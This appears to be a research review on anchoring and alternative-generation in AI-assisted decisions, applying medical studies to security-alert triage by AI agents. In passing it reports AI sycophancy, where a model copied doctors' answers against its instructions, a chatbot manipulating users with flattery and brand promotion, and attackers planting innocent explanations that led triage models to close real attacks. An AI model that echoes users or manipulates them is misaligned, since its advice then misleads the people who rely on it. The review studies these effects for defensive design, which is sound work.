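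If judging the case first makes analysts equally less likely to accept right and wrong verdicts, it causes more errors than it prevents when the machine is usually right. Suppose a SOC's "benign" labels are right 95 per cent of the time, and judging first makes analysts 5 percentage points less likely to accept each one, whether right or wrong. For every 1,000 such labels, the analysts would catch 2.5 more attacks and raise 47.5 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack is more than 19 times as harmful as a false alarm.

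Radiologists who had answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This undermines one of the main arguments for judging first, that disagreement warns people to look again. The study had only 19 participants, so the finding needs repeating. Still, a SOC could guard against the problem by automatically sending disagreements to another analyst.

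### Seventy doctors and a custom GPT

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in a trial of 70 American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. They used a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working with a doctor.

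Twenty-seven doctors pasted the case into the AI and read its five diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. The other 43 wrote their answers first, using ordinary reference sources, and then pasted in both the case and their answers. The AI gave its own analysis and compared it with theirs, and the doctors could then revise their answers.

Doctors who judged first averaged 75 per cent before consulting the AI and 82 per cent afterwards. Those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85 per cent. The 3-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The true difference could be anything from about 2 points in favour of judging first to nearly 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

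The group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Everett and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but their t-test treats each case as if it came from a different doctor, when most doctors contributed several. If results from the same doctor have a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error grows from about 7.5 points to about 9, and the difference could be due to chance.

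It would not be surprising if doctors who saw the AI's answers first scored higher, because the AI alone did better than the doctors alone. The AI's score is 90 per cent in the paper's abstract, 87 per cent in the results and a median of 89.5 in the discussion, so the first figure may be a rounded median and the second a mean. With either figure, a doctor who copied the AI's answers would have scored at least as well as the average doctor in each group.

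The paper doesn't mention any errors deliberately added to the AI's answers, so the trial gave doctors little chance to benefit from judging the case first. The AI did make some mistakes of its own. One analysis listed a fever in a patient whose temperature was only 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), and the doctor reading it objected, despite having seen the AI's answer first. Among the doctors who judged first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. The other group gave no unaided answers, so the same comparison isn't possible for them.

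### When the machine reads the human's answer

The AI in the trial was explicitly instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. But the doctors who judged first had pasted their answers in with the case, and the facilitator noticed that the AI's analyses seemed to follow those answers.

Everett and colleagues checked this on 29 cases from each group. For the judge-first group, they looked at whether all three of a doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list. They did 48 per cent of the time when the AI had been given the doctor's answers, but only 3 per cent of the time when it had analysed the same written cases without any doctor's answers. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 per cent.

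The researchers chose this comparison only after seeing the transcripts, and the sample came from only two of the six cases. Still, a gap of 45 points is far too large to be due to chance with 29 cases per group. Everett and colleagues link the gap to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may arise because people rate agreeable answers highly during training. The doctors used the system in December 2024 and January 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

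Copying makes a second opinion much less useful. Suppose an analyst has recorded "benign" before an agent examines the alert. In the table, an independent agent also chooses "benign" for 90 per cent of harmless alerts and 30 per cent of attacks. Another agent is just as accurate when it judges for itself, but it copies the analyst half the time.

| | Agrees if harmless | Agrees if an attack | Support that agreement gives to "benign" | Attacks it flags |
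|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agent | 90% | 30% | 3 to 1 | 70% |
| Agent that copies half the time | 95% | 65% | 1.5 to 1 | 35% |

The copying agent flags half as many of the attacks the analyst missed. Its agreement is also much weaker evidence than it looks, so an analyst who doesn't know about the copying will feel reassured for no good reason. On the REVERSE ticket, the traffic justified the agent's change of verdict, but the exchange doesn't show whether the agent would have kept a correct verdict if the analyst had pushed for a wrong one.

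This also makes the two groups of doctors harder to compare. Those who judged first may have scored slightly lower because they discounted the AI's advice, or because the AI gave them less new advice.

### Moles, rashes and the order of answers

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; since published in *Nature Medicine* under another title) compared people who judged a case before seeing the AI's verdict with people who saw the verdict first. The AI never saw the human's answer. In one experiment, 623 people with no medical background each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the mark was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI judged ten correctly and two incorrectly for every participant. In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors offered up to three diagnoses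 for each of 12 skin conditions, and the AI was right about 79 per cent of the time.

Everyone answered twice, so both groups had the same number of chances to think. Some participants judged the photograph alone, then saw the AI's prediction and answered again. The others saw the prediction with the photograph and answered, then the researchers hid the prediction and asked them to reconsider. The researchers also varied what came with the prediction: only a confidence level, a heat map of the important parts of the photograph, similar photographs, or a written explanation from a language model.

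The table compares people who judged first with those who saw the AI first, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience. For the doctors, accuracy refers to their leading diagnosis.

| | Lay people | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answer | 5.4 points lower | 22.6 points lower |
| Accuracy of final answer | 0.5 points higher | 2.0 points lower |
| Share of deferential participants | 7 to 10 points lower | From no difference to 12 points lower |

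The first row shows only that people did better with this AI than without it. The two groups of lay people ended with almost the same accuracy, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The doctors' final answers were also similar, but the margin of error was about 7 points, so the experiment could have missed a useful difference.

Hiding the prediction from people who had already seen it barely changed their average accuracy. A SOC therefore shouldn't expect an independent opinion from an analyst who has read the verdict and then tries to ignore it.

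The claim that seeing the AI first made people more deferential is based on the table's last row. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on photographs where the AI was also right. For lay people, this meant getting both of the AI's wrong predictions wrong. They compared the two orders separately for each of the four kinds of explanation, and none of the differences was statistically significant after adjustment. But all four differences were in the same direction, and each came from a different group of people. They average about 9 points, with a margin of 5 or 6, which is fairly good evidence that the order affected lay people.

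The evidence is weaker for doctors. When a language model's written explanation came with the prediction, the share of doctors who deferred to the AI was 19 points higher if they saw the prediction first. After adjustment, the difference was 12 points, with a margin of error of about 17. When the prediction came with only a confidence level, the order made no difference. Across all four kinds of explanation, the average difference was about 8 points, with a margin of error of 9.

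The measure also suits the doctors poorly, because working alone they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a doctor who ignored the AI completely would still get both of two cases wrong about 78 per cent of the time, and so be counted as deferential. Wrong predictions hardly reduced the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that doctors resisted the AI's mistakes, but accuracy that starts near 11.5 per cent can't fall very far.

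The researchers have described the effect of order with varying confidence. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. In the journal version's abstract, reproduced on Stanford's *All Publications* page, they wrote only that seeing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Xu went further in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, and described the effect as visible even among physicians. The journal's wording fits the data best.

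Wrong predictions still misled lay people who judged first. Their accuracy fell by 14.6 points when they saw a wrong prediction with only a confidence level, and by 21.1 points when they saw one with a language model's explanation. Right predictions raised accuracy by 8.6 and 13.4 points respectively, and because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, people gained overall. Accuracy rose by 6 points over all the photographs, half of which showed melanoma, and by about 11 points on harmless moles, so it must have risen by only about 1 point on melanomas. Similarly, verdicts in the Microsoft trial were much more useful for dismissing harmless emails than for catching attacks.

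### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments may come from how often the machine was right. The effect of judging first on accuracy has two parts:

change in accuracy = share of wrong verdicts × gain when the verdict is wrong − share of right verdicts × loss when the verdict is right

If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, judging first breaks even only when the gain on each wrong verdict is nine times the loss on each right one. If the machine is right 60 per cent of the time, the gain need only be 1.5 times the loss. Everett's AI scored close to 90 per cent and no one had planted errors in its advice, so a doctor had more to lose by resisting it than by accepting it. Xu's lay participants saw 12 predictions, two of them wrong. Their equal final scores could mean that the order had no effect, or that a large gain on the two wrong predictions cancelled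 a small loss on the other ten.

The experiments also measured different things. Buçinca and colleagues emphasised how often people followed wrong advice, the measure on which judging first should look best. Everett's main measure was the total score, which also includes the benefit of good advice. Xu's measure of deference excludes that benefit, which is how the researchers could find signs of more deference without finding worse final answers.

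Xu and colleagues call their results clear evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. That claim is too strong, because the final answers were equally accurate. The argument for judging first is better where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A SOC might accept the same or slightly lower overall accuracy if analysts missed fewer attacks. But none of these experiments weighted errors by the harm they would do.

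### Setting the order in a SOC

Copying is simple to prevent in triage because the agent doesn't need to wait for the analyst. A SOC could store the agent's verdict, hide it until the analyst has answered, and keep the analyst's notes from the agent until then. The two opinions would then be independent.

Time is a greater obstacle. The doctors in Everett's study took less than a minute longer per case when they judged first, averaging 688 seconds compared with 631 when they saw the AI first. But someone had already collected the patient's history, examination and test results for them. An analyst who judged first would have to run the lookups as well. Alternatively, the agent could show the evidence it has gathered and hide only its conclusion. That would be much quicker, although an analyst who relied on that evidence would still miss anything the agent hadn't collected, such as the web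 request on the REVERSE ticket.

A SOC that can't have analysts judge every alert before seeing the agent's verdict could have them do so for some alerts, but it would have to choose those alerts at random. If it hid the verdict only on alerts the agent had labelled "benign", analysts would soon learn that a hidden verdict meant "benign", and the label would influence them as if they could see it.

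After the first judgement, the machine can offer other possibilities instead of a verdict. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about Xu's experiments, suggests having people give their own hypothesis and then using the AI to point out other conditions they should consider. An analyst who had recorded "malicious" on the REVERSE ticket might then see "automated crawler requesting an image" and know what to check.

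## Does it help to put alternatives beside the verdict?

A triage agent could list other explanations next to its verdict, so that the analyst doesn't have to think of any. Doctors have a standard list of this kind, the *differential diagnosis*, which gives the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked. The most direct test, with 101 radiologists, found no clear gain in accuracy from an AI's ranked list. Radiologists who saw the list also tended to keep the AI's first choice when it was wrong. Radiologists did better when the AI gave one diagnosis and the reasoning behind it.

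### Producing an alternative and reading one

Producing an alternative takes effort and fails if the analyst has never come across the true explanation, whereas reading one takes seconds and doesn't depend on what the analyst already knows. *Who Does What?*, which classifies the roles people give language models in decisions, similarly distinguishes roles that force people to think, such as asking guiding questions, from roles that spare them effort.

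A list of alternatives can help people, especially novices, consider more possibilities. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students used a language model and 34 used ordinary resources such as Google. Students included the right diagnosis in their top five suggestions 91.2 per cent of the time with the model and 47.1 per cent without it. Those with the model averaged 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the others. The study shows that a model can supply diagnoses that novices miss, but not that a list would keep someone from accepting a wrong verdict printed above it.

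A list can also give the machine's first choice more credit than it deserves. Weak alternatives make the top entry look strong by comparison, even though the evidence for it hasn't changed. A list of several entries may also look complete, so the reader doesn't ask what is missing.

Police fingerprint databases return ranked lists of candidates. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012) tested how the ranking affects examiners by moving the true match up or down the lists that 23 of them received. Examiners missed the match more often when it was lower down. They were also more likely to wrongly declare a match with a print near the top, even when the true match was further down the same list. The ranking affected their answers even though they were experts who could compare the prints directly. Some preference for the top is reasonable, because the software normally puts the most similar prints there.

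Practice with lists of alternatives may not help much. David White and colleagues (2015) tested passport officers who regularly checked lists of similar faces produced by recognition software. The officers did no better than students, but specialist face examiners outperformed both groups by about 20 percentage points.

### Four ways to present a diagnosis

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared a list with other formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The participants were 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists wrote their diagnosis in their own words with no time limit.

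One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from the language model GPT-4, including any mistakes it made. The advice was one diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with a short comment on each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

| What the radiologists saw | Number of radiologists | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) | How often they gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
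|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points higher (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first entry | 2.5 points higher (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points higher (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(Where the last column gives a range, the lower figure is for cases where the AI's explanation was sound despite the wrong diagnosis, and the higher figure is for cases where the explanation was wrong too.)

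The groups' approximate scores follow from other figures in the paper. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted the AI's correct diagnoses at least 90.8 per cent of the time, so they must have scored at least 73 per cent overall. They scored below 80 per cent, because the AI alone beat every group. Radiologists without AI therefore scored between about 60 and 68 per cent.

The step-by-step group beat the list group by 9.7 points, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The list group's results were not clearly different from those of the group without AI, so the experiment doesn't show that a list is worse than no AI. But a list of alternatives is supposed to protect people when the first answer is wrong, and in those cases these radiologists repeated the wrong answer at least 63 per cent of the time.

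A list can leave out the correct diagnosis, as it did in one of the cases. A 59-year-old woman had pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass behind the eye and others in her liver. She had a melanoma of the eye. GPT-4 listed metastatic carcinoma first, a different kind of cancer that has spread. Its list also included lymphoma, sarcoma, sarcoidosis and an inflammatory condition. A radiologist could have compared all five carefully without considering melanoma. The step-by-step version named melanoma and gave the long-standing blindness as one reason.

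The right diagnosis was first on the list in 13 of the 20 cases, second in 3 and missing in 4. The third, fourth and fifth entries were never right, so a list of two would have contained the answer just as often. Reading past the first entry could have gained someone at most 3 more correct diagnoses.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list may have narrowed the radiologists' thinking to the conditions it named. They cite research on *fault trees*, which are diagrams that divide a failure into its possible causes. That research suggests that people are less likely to notice a missing cause when the diagram names more of the others. Long lists also backfired in the laboratory experiments, but the explanation there was that people struggled to produce the alternatives themselves.

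### How much of this is the list's fault?

Some of the list's poor result could come from the AI's answers rather than the format. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for five diagnoses, its first choice was right in 13 cases, compared with 15 when they asked for one and 16 when they asked it to reason step by step, so someone who copied the first entry would have done worse with the list. But after adjusting for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, Spitzer and colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer were about 2.8 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the list.

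The rates at which radiologists repeated wrong advice are harder to compare, because the wrong advice differed between formats. "Metastatic carcinoma" is a tempting answer for the woman with the eye tumour, and some radiologists might have chosen it without help. The paper doesn't report how often the group without AI gave the same wrong diagnoses, so we can't calculate how many errors the advice added. The gap between 30 per cent and at least 63 per cent is large, but it comes from only a handful of cases per format.

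The researchers also looked at only the cases, apparently eight, where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists scored 77.6 per cent on these without AI, 89.6 with a bare diagnosis, 95.8 with the list and 94.0 with step-by-step reasoning. The AI was presumably right on most or all of these cases, so the list seems to have been as useful as the reasoning when its first entry was correct, and any harm from the list came in the other cases.

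The list looks worse in a further analysis, which adjusted for how long the radiologists took and the length of both the advice and their answers. In that analysis, the list group scored 4.8 points below the group without AI. This result is hard to interpret because the format itself could affect how long people take and how much they write, so the adjustment may remove part of the format's effect. Another 42 people agreed to take part but didn't finish, and if one format led more of the weaker or busier radiologists to quit than another, the groups would no longer be comparable.

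Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning worked because radiologists could check it, whereas the list gave no explicit reasoning for its entries. But the list briefly justified each entry, and it was slightly longer than the step-by-step version (209 words on average, compared with 189).

The effort of checking may matter more. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes five studies by Vasconcelos and others, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less work than doing the task. A radiologist can reject a chain of reasoning by finding one step that doesn't fit the scan, but checking five diagnoses means comparing each with the scan, which is not much easier than diagnosing from scratch.

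If this is right, a triage report should state its reasons as claims that an analyst can check quickly. On the REVERSE ticket, a useful reason would have been "the request contains a database command", with a link to the request, because an analyst could have seen within seconds that the claim was false.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical change he called *evaluative AI*, in which the machine makes no recommendation. The person chooses a hypothesis, and the machine shows the evidence for and against it. The person can then do the same for another hypothesis and decide between them. This resembles Heuer's matrix, except that the machine fills in the cells and nobody counts the inconsistencies.

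Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024 using the *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each finding gets a positive or negative number that shows how much it contributes. The researchers reported that people shown these numbers made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation, but rejected good advice slightly more often.

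With invented figures, the final evidence on the REVERSE ticket might look like this:

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence for an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rule matched | 2 | 0.7 |
| Some VirusTotal detections | 3 | 1.1 |
| Request was for an image with "Reverse" in its name | 1/50 | −3.9 |
| **Total** | **0.12** | **−2.1** |

The display makes it obvious that the image request outweighs everything else. But the agent hadn't considered the request when it gave its first verdict, so its table would have had only the first two rows, both pointing to an attack. Removing the word "malicious" from the top would not have supplied the missing evidence. The display would also need a line for evidence the agent had not examined.

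*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) tested a simpler way of withholding a recommendation. Participants read eight summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and chose whether to send medical help or contact the police. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion. A biased AI's recommendations led people to call the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending a response, people's decisions stayed about as unbiased as they were without it. The result suggests that people can discount a machine's opinion more easily when it comes without a recommendation, though a flag is not evidence for and against a hypothesis.

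Withholding the recommendation deprives people of better advice when the machine is more accurate than they are. It may also work best for people with a high need for cognition, according to earlier work cited in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

### Making people question the answer

A SOC could instead leave the verdict in place and make the analyst question it. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tried three kinds of cognitive forcing with 373 people who used an AI's recommendations to judge the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none reduced the bias from the recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. That fits the earlier experiment on pictures of meals, in which people with a high need for cognition benefited most. The result is a reason not to assume that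 forcing works the same way on every task, though it doesn't prove that forcing had no effect here.

The kind of question may matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to complete writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

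Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't make the task more mentally demanding. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Participants still thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, so a SOC that chose a prompt by asking its analysts might pick the weaker one.

Writing tasks are very different from triage, and a draft is not right or wrong in the way a verdict is. Still, the result suggests that a form could ask the analyst "What must be true for this verdict to be right?" instead of "What else could explain this alert?" For the verdict on the REVERSE ticket to be right, the word must have come from a database command. That gives the analyst a reason to check the web request, even if they have never heard of harmless filenames triggering the rule.

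Ghosh and colleagues also say the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues showed that people relied less on an AI when they had to consider why it might be wrong. None of the experiment's three forcing designs required this, so its results aren't evidence that requiring people to consider alternatives helps.

Professionals may object to the time any such step takes. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, showed six Danish eye specialists a prototype that added three steps to their diagnostic software, including considering the opposite. The specialists recognised the danger of anchoring but worried about the delay. They disagreed about whether the steps would make them more accurate, and some thought their accuracy could not improve. They saw more value in the steps for complicated cases.

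The same hospital's existing software looks only for eye damage from diabetes, so a clear result does not rule out glaucoma or a tumour. Some of the specialists found this misleading. A triage agent can likewise list only the explanations that its data and instructions allow it to consider.

### One model proposes, another objects

The machine could also check the alternatives before it gives the analyst a verdict. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a triage system called AIDA that works this way. One language model, the Strategist, chooses what to search for and then commits to a verdict with supporting evidence. A second, the Adversary, receives the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and can flag that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that something important is missing. A third, the Judge, decides the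 case or orders another round of searches, with a limit of three rounds.

The system sets a higher standard for closing an alert than for escalating one. It must have concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can close one only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing. A search that finds nothing doesn't count as evidence of harmlessness.

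In one example, the Strategist classified seven successful logins to an email account within three minutes as an attack, with 95 per cent confidence. The Adversary objected that there had been no failed logins and no connection from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert. The objection named a specific harmless cause and tied it to the evidence, as an analyst required to consider alternatives should.

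The researchers tested AIDA on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, of which 225 came from attacks. It missed 7 attacks and raised 12 false alarms. Five common ways of organising a language model's work each missed at least 91 attacks with the same model and search tools. In two of those methods, the model reviewed its own decisions, and the review made them less accurate. In one of the two, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79.

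The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly changing "malicious" to "benign". Without these reversals, AIDA would have raised 43 false alarms instead of 12 and missed the same 7 attacks. The large fall in missed attacks therefore happened during the Strategist's investigation, before the challenge, and was probably due in part to the stricter standard for closing an alert. AIDA made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

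A smaller test on 300 alerts supports the same conclusion. The Strategist alone and the full system each caught 50 of 54 attacks, but the Strategist raised 5 false alarms and the full system raised 1. The difference in overall performance was small enough to be due to chance. The full system processed more than five times as much text.

The main test was also easier in one respect than real triage. Two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating all the alerts from those two rules and no others would have caught more attacks than AIDA, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known this in advance, but it means few attacks in the test closely resembled harmless alerts, and an alternative explanation matters most when they do.

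On a second simulated network with a wider range of attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks, with 2 false alarms among 337 alerts. It missed one attack because the Strategist searched for one web address and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge received the same incomplete evidence, and both classified the alert as harmless. An objector that can't run its own searches can point out that evidence is missing but can't retrieve it.

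None of this shows how AIDA would affect an analyst. The system records the evidence, the proposed verdict, the objection and the Judge's decision, but Tsegai and colleagues leave how analysts use that record to future work. A good objection might prompt an analyst to check the evidence. But a verdict upheld after an objection may also look more trustworthy than an unchallenged one, just as the top entry on a list looks better beside weak alternatives.

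The missed attacks are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. AIDA rates the strength of each objection from 0 to 1, and the rating was 0.2 or lower whenever the Judge upheld the Strategist. These cases included all seven missed attacks in the main test. An analyst who opened one of those tickets would have seen a "benign" verdict, a weak objection and the Judge's endorsement.

### A warning instead of an alternative

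A warning about the machine's answer doesn't require the person or the machine to name an alternative. Qazi and colleagues tested such a warning in their second trial, with 72 doctors trained in using AI. As in the first trial, each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

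The remedy combined ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test with a warning specific to each case, shown as a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The researchers got the rating by averaging the assessments of three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

Doctors who saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This score combines all six cases. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those was about 15 points, but some of the benefit could have come from doctors making better use of sound advice when they saw a green light.

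The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show which one helped. The ratings for each case seem the likelier cause, because a doctor could use only these to identify which recommendations to doubt. ChatGPT's advice was wrong in half the cases by design, so a general accuracy figure much above 50 per cent would have encouraged doctors to trust the advice too much, as the false figure did in Rastogi's experiments.

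*AI Watchdog* offers some further support for simple warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare for a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand. People went along with 71.7 per cent of its manipulative recommendations without warnings, and 53.7 per cent when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. When they also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0 per cent, which was not significantly different from either of the others, so the written response added no detectable benefit. The groups were small, and resisting a sales pitch is a different task from checking a diagnosis.

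In a SOC, a warning's value would depend on whether the models checking the verdict make the same mistakes as the agent. Planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to spot, because the model that wrote the original advice didn't make them. An attack that fools one model may also fool the others.

Suppose again that "benign" labels are right 95 per cent of the time, and that the checking models put warnings on 10 per cent of the correct labels and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 labels, 130 would get warnings, and 35 of those would be on attacks. An alert with a warning would then have a 27 per cent chance of being an attack, compared with less than 2 per cent for an alert without one. An analyst could sensibly spend most of their time on the alerts with warnings.

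If the models make most of the same mistakes as the agent and catch only 20 per cent of the wrong labels, only 10 of the 105 warnings would be attacks. The other 40 attacks would carry a green light. An analyst who had learned to trust the light would be less likely to find them than one who had never seen it.

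## Which findings fail to carry over to security triage?

Most experiments on considering alternatives gave people a few dozen cases at most, and nobody had tampered with the evidence. A SOC analyst faces an opponent, a queue of almost entirely harmless alerts, and the same form on every ticket. Most of these differences make the experiments overstate how useful a requirement to consider alternatives would be in a SOC, though a few make them understate it. Researchers have tested hardly any of these differences on analysts, so much of this comparison is inference.

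### Labels instead of numbers

The size of an anchoring effect in marks or percentage points doesn't predict how many triage decisions a verdict will change. The car dealers who heard a price could move their estimates part of the way towards it, but an analyst who reads "benign" has to either close the alert or escalate it. When the evidence is strong, even a large shift in the analyst's estimate may not change that decision. The doctors' estimates moved, for example, but their treatments didn't. When the estimate is near the threshold, a small shift is enough to change the decision. Experiments with numbers probably overstate the harm on clear alerts and understate it on borderline ones. Only the doctors' results support this directly, and the rest is inference.

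Sorting alerts into two labels also hides differences that matter. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts raised over four years at an American supercomputing centre. Only 0.01 per cent were connected to a successful attack. In roughly the last two years of data, at least 27 per cent came from attack attempts that did no damage, and 49 per cent were *benign triggers*, in which the rule correctly matched its pattern but the activity had a legitimate reason.

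The opposite of "malicious" could be an approved scan, a misfiring rule or a real attack that failed, which is another reason to ask for a specific alternative.

### Rare attacks

Wrong verdicts were common in most of the experiments. Half the recommendations were wrong in Qazi's second trial, and one "benign" label in 20 was wrong in the Microsoft trial. In a real queue, one in several hundred might be wrong. A requirement to consider alternatives can only prevent an error when the verdict is wrong, so it would help less often in a real queue than in these experiments.

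People also search differently when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in artificial images of baggage. When the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets they missed rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later experiments have repeated the result many times. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40 per cent or more among untrained people when targets appear in 10 per cent of images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

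*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis so far, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's decision threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift towards answering "nothing there". Their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger effects, which often means disappointing results went unpublished. Most of the studies put targets in 2 to 5 per cent of images, and few went below 1 per cent, where many alert queues lie.

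*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) looked for the same effect in email. Participants did simulated clerical work on 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, and attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate, even after allowing for how few there were. The security company Kaspersky gives the sample as 33 students. At 1 per cent, each person received only three attacks, so if a third of the students worked at each rate, that result is based on about 33 attacks. The study is good evidence that rarity matters outside picture searches, but not of how steeply performance falls as attacks become rarer.

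Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox": the more attacks an automated filter removes, the more likely people are to miss the rest. If this holds for triage, analysts in a real queue would miss more of the agent's errors than analysts in the Microsoft trial did. This is an inference, since the students saw no machine verdicts. Some extra reluctance to flag an attack is also justified when attacks are rare.

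Attempts to cure the effect are more relevant to a compulsory step. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people catch more of the rare ones, but people also raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay reduced the shift, so slowing people down can help, but a SOC can't rely on a pause alone.

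In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for rare or common targets, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If they are right, a question that brings the analyst's attention back to the alert could help even when the analyst can't think of a good alternative. It would stop helping once the analyst could answer it without paying attention.

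### An opponent who writes part of the evidence

Security triage differs from medical diagnosis because attackers try to make their work look routine. They choose some of what the analyst reads, such as file and account names, so a harmless-looking detail is weaker evidence that the activity is harmless.

Suppose that half the harmless alerts from a detection rule involve an innocent-looking filename, compared with 1 per cent of attacks. Such a filename then has a likelihood ratio of 1/50, so it divides the odds of an attack by 50. If one attacker in ten starts using such names on purpose, they appear in about 11 per cent of attacks, and the filename divides the odds by only about 4.6. An analyst who learned from old tickets how much weight to give the filename would close alerts too readily.

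The studies of structured reflection in medicine and the intelligence exercise with four tribes both used facts that people could take at face value. In security, an attacker may have planted a harmless explanation, so asking for one is riskier than those results suggest. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this on language models in a simulation of a very large company's systems. A model removed 90 per cent of the false positives it received but also closed 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks, and innocent explanations planted by attackers raised that share. No analysts took part, so applying the result to people is an inference, though they would read the same planted text.

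Some evidence is much harder to fake because the attack can't work without leaving it. The filename on the REVERSE ticket was harmless, but the better reason to close the alert was that the request contained no database command, which an SQL injection needs. An analyst who proposes a harmless cause should test it against evidence like this rather than against a name or description that an attacker could have chosen.

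### Few closed alerts get a confirmed answer

Experiments with feedback probably overstate how quickly analysts would notice that an agent was unreliable, or that their own alternatives were poor. Rastogi's participants learned the right answer after every practice case, and the players of the debiasing games got personal feedback. In a SOC, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, a closed alert may receive no further review.

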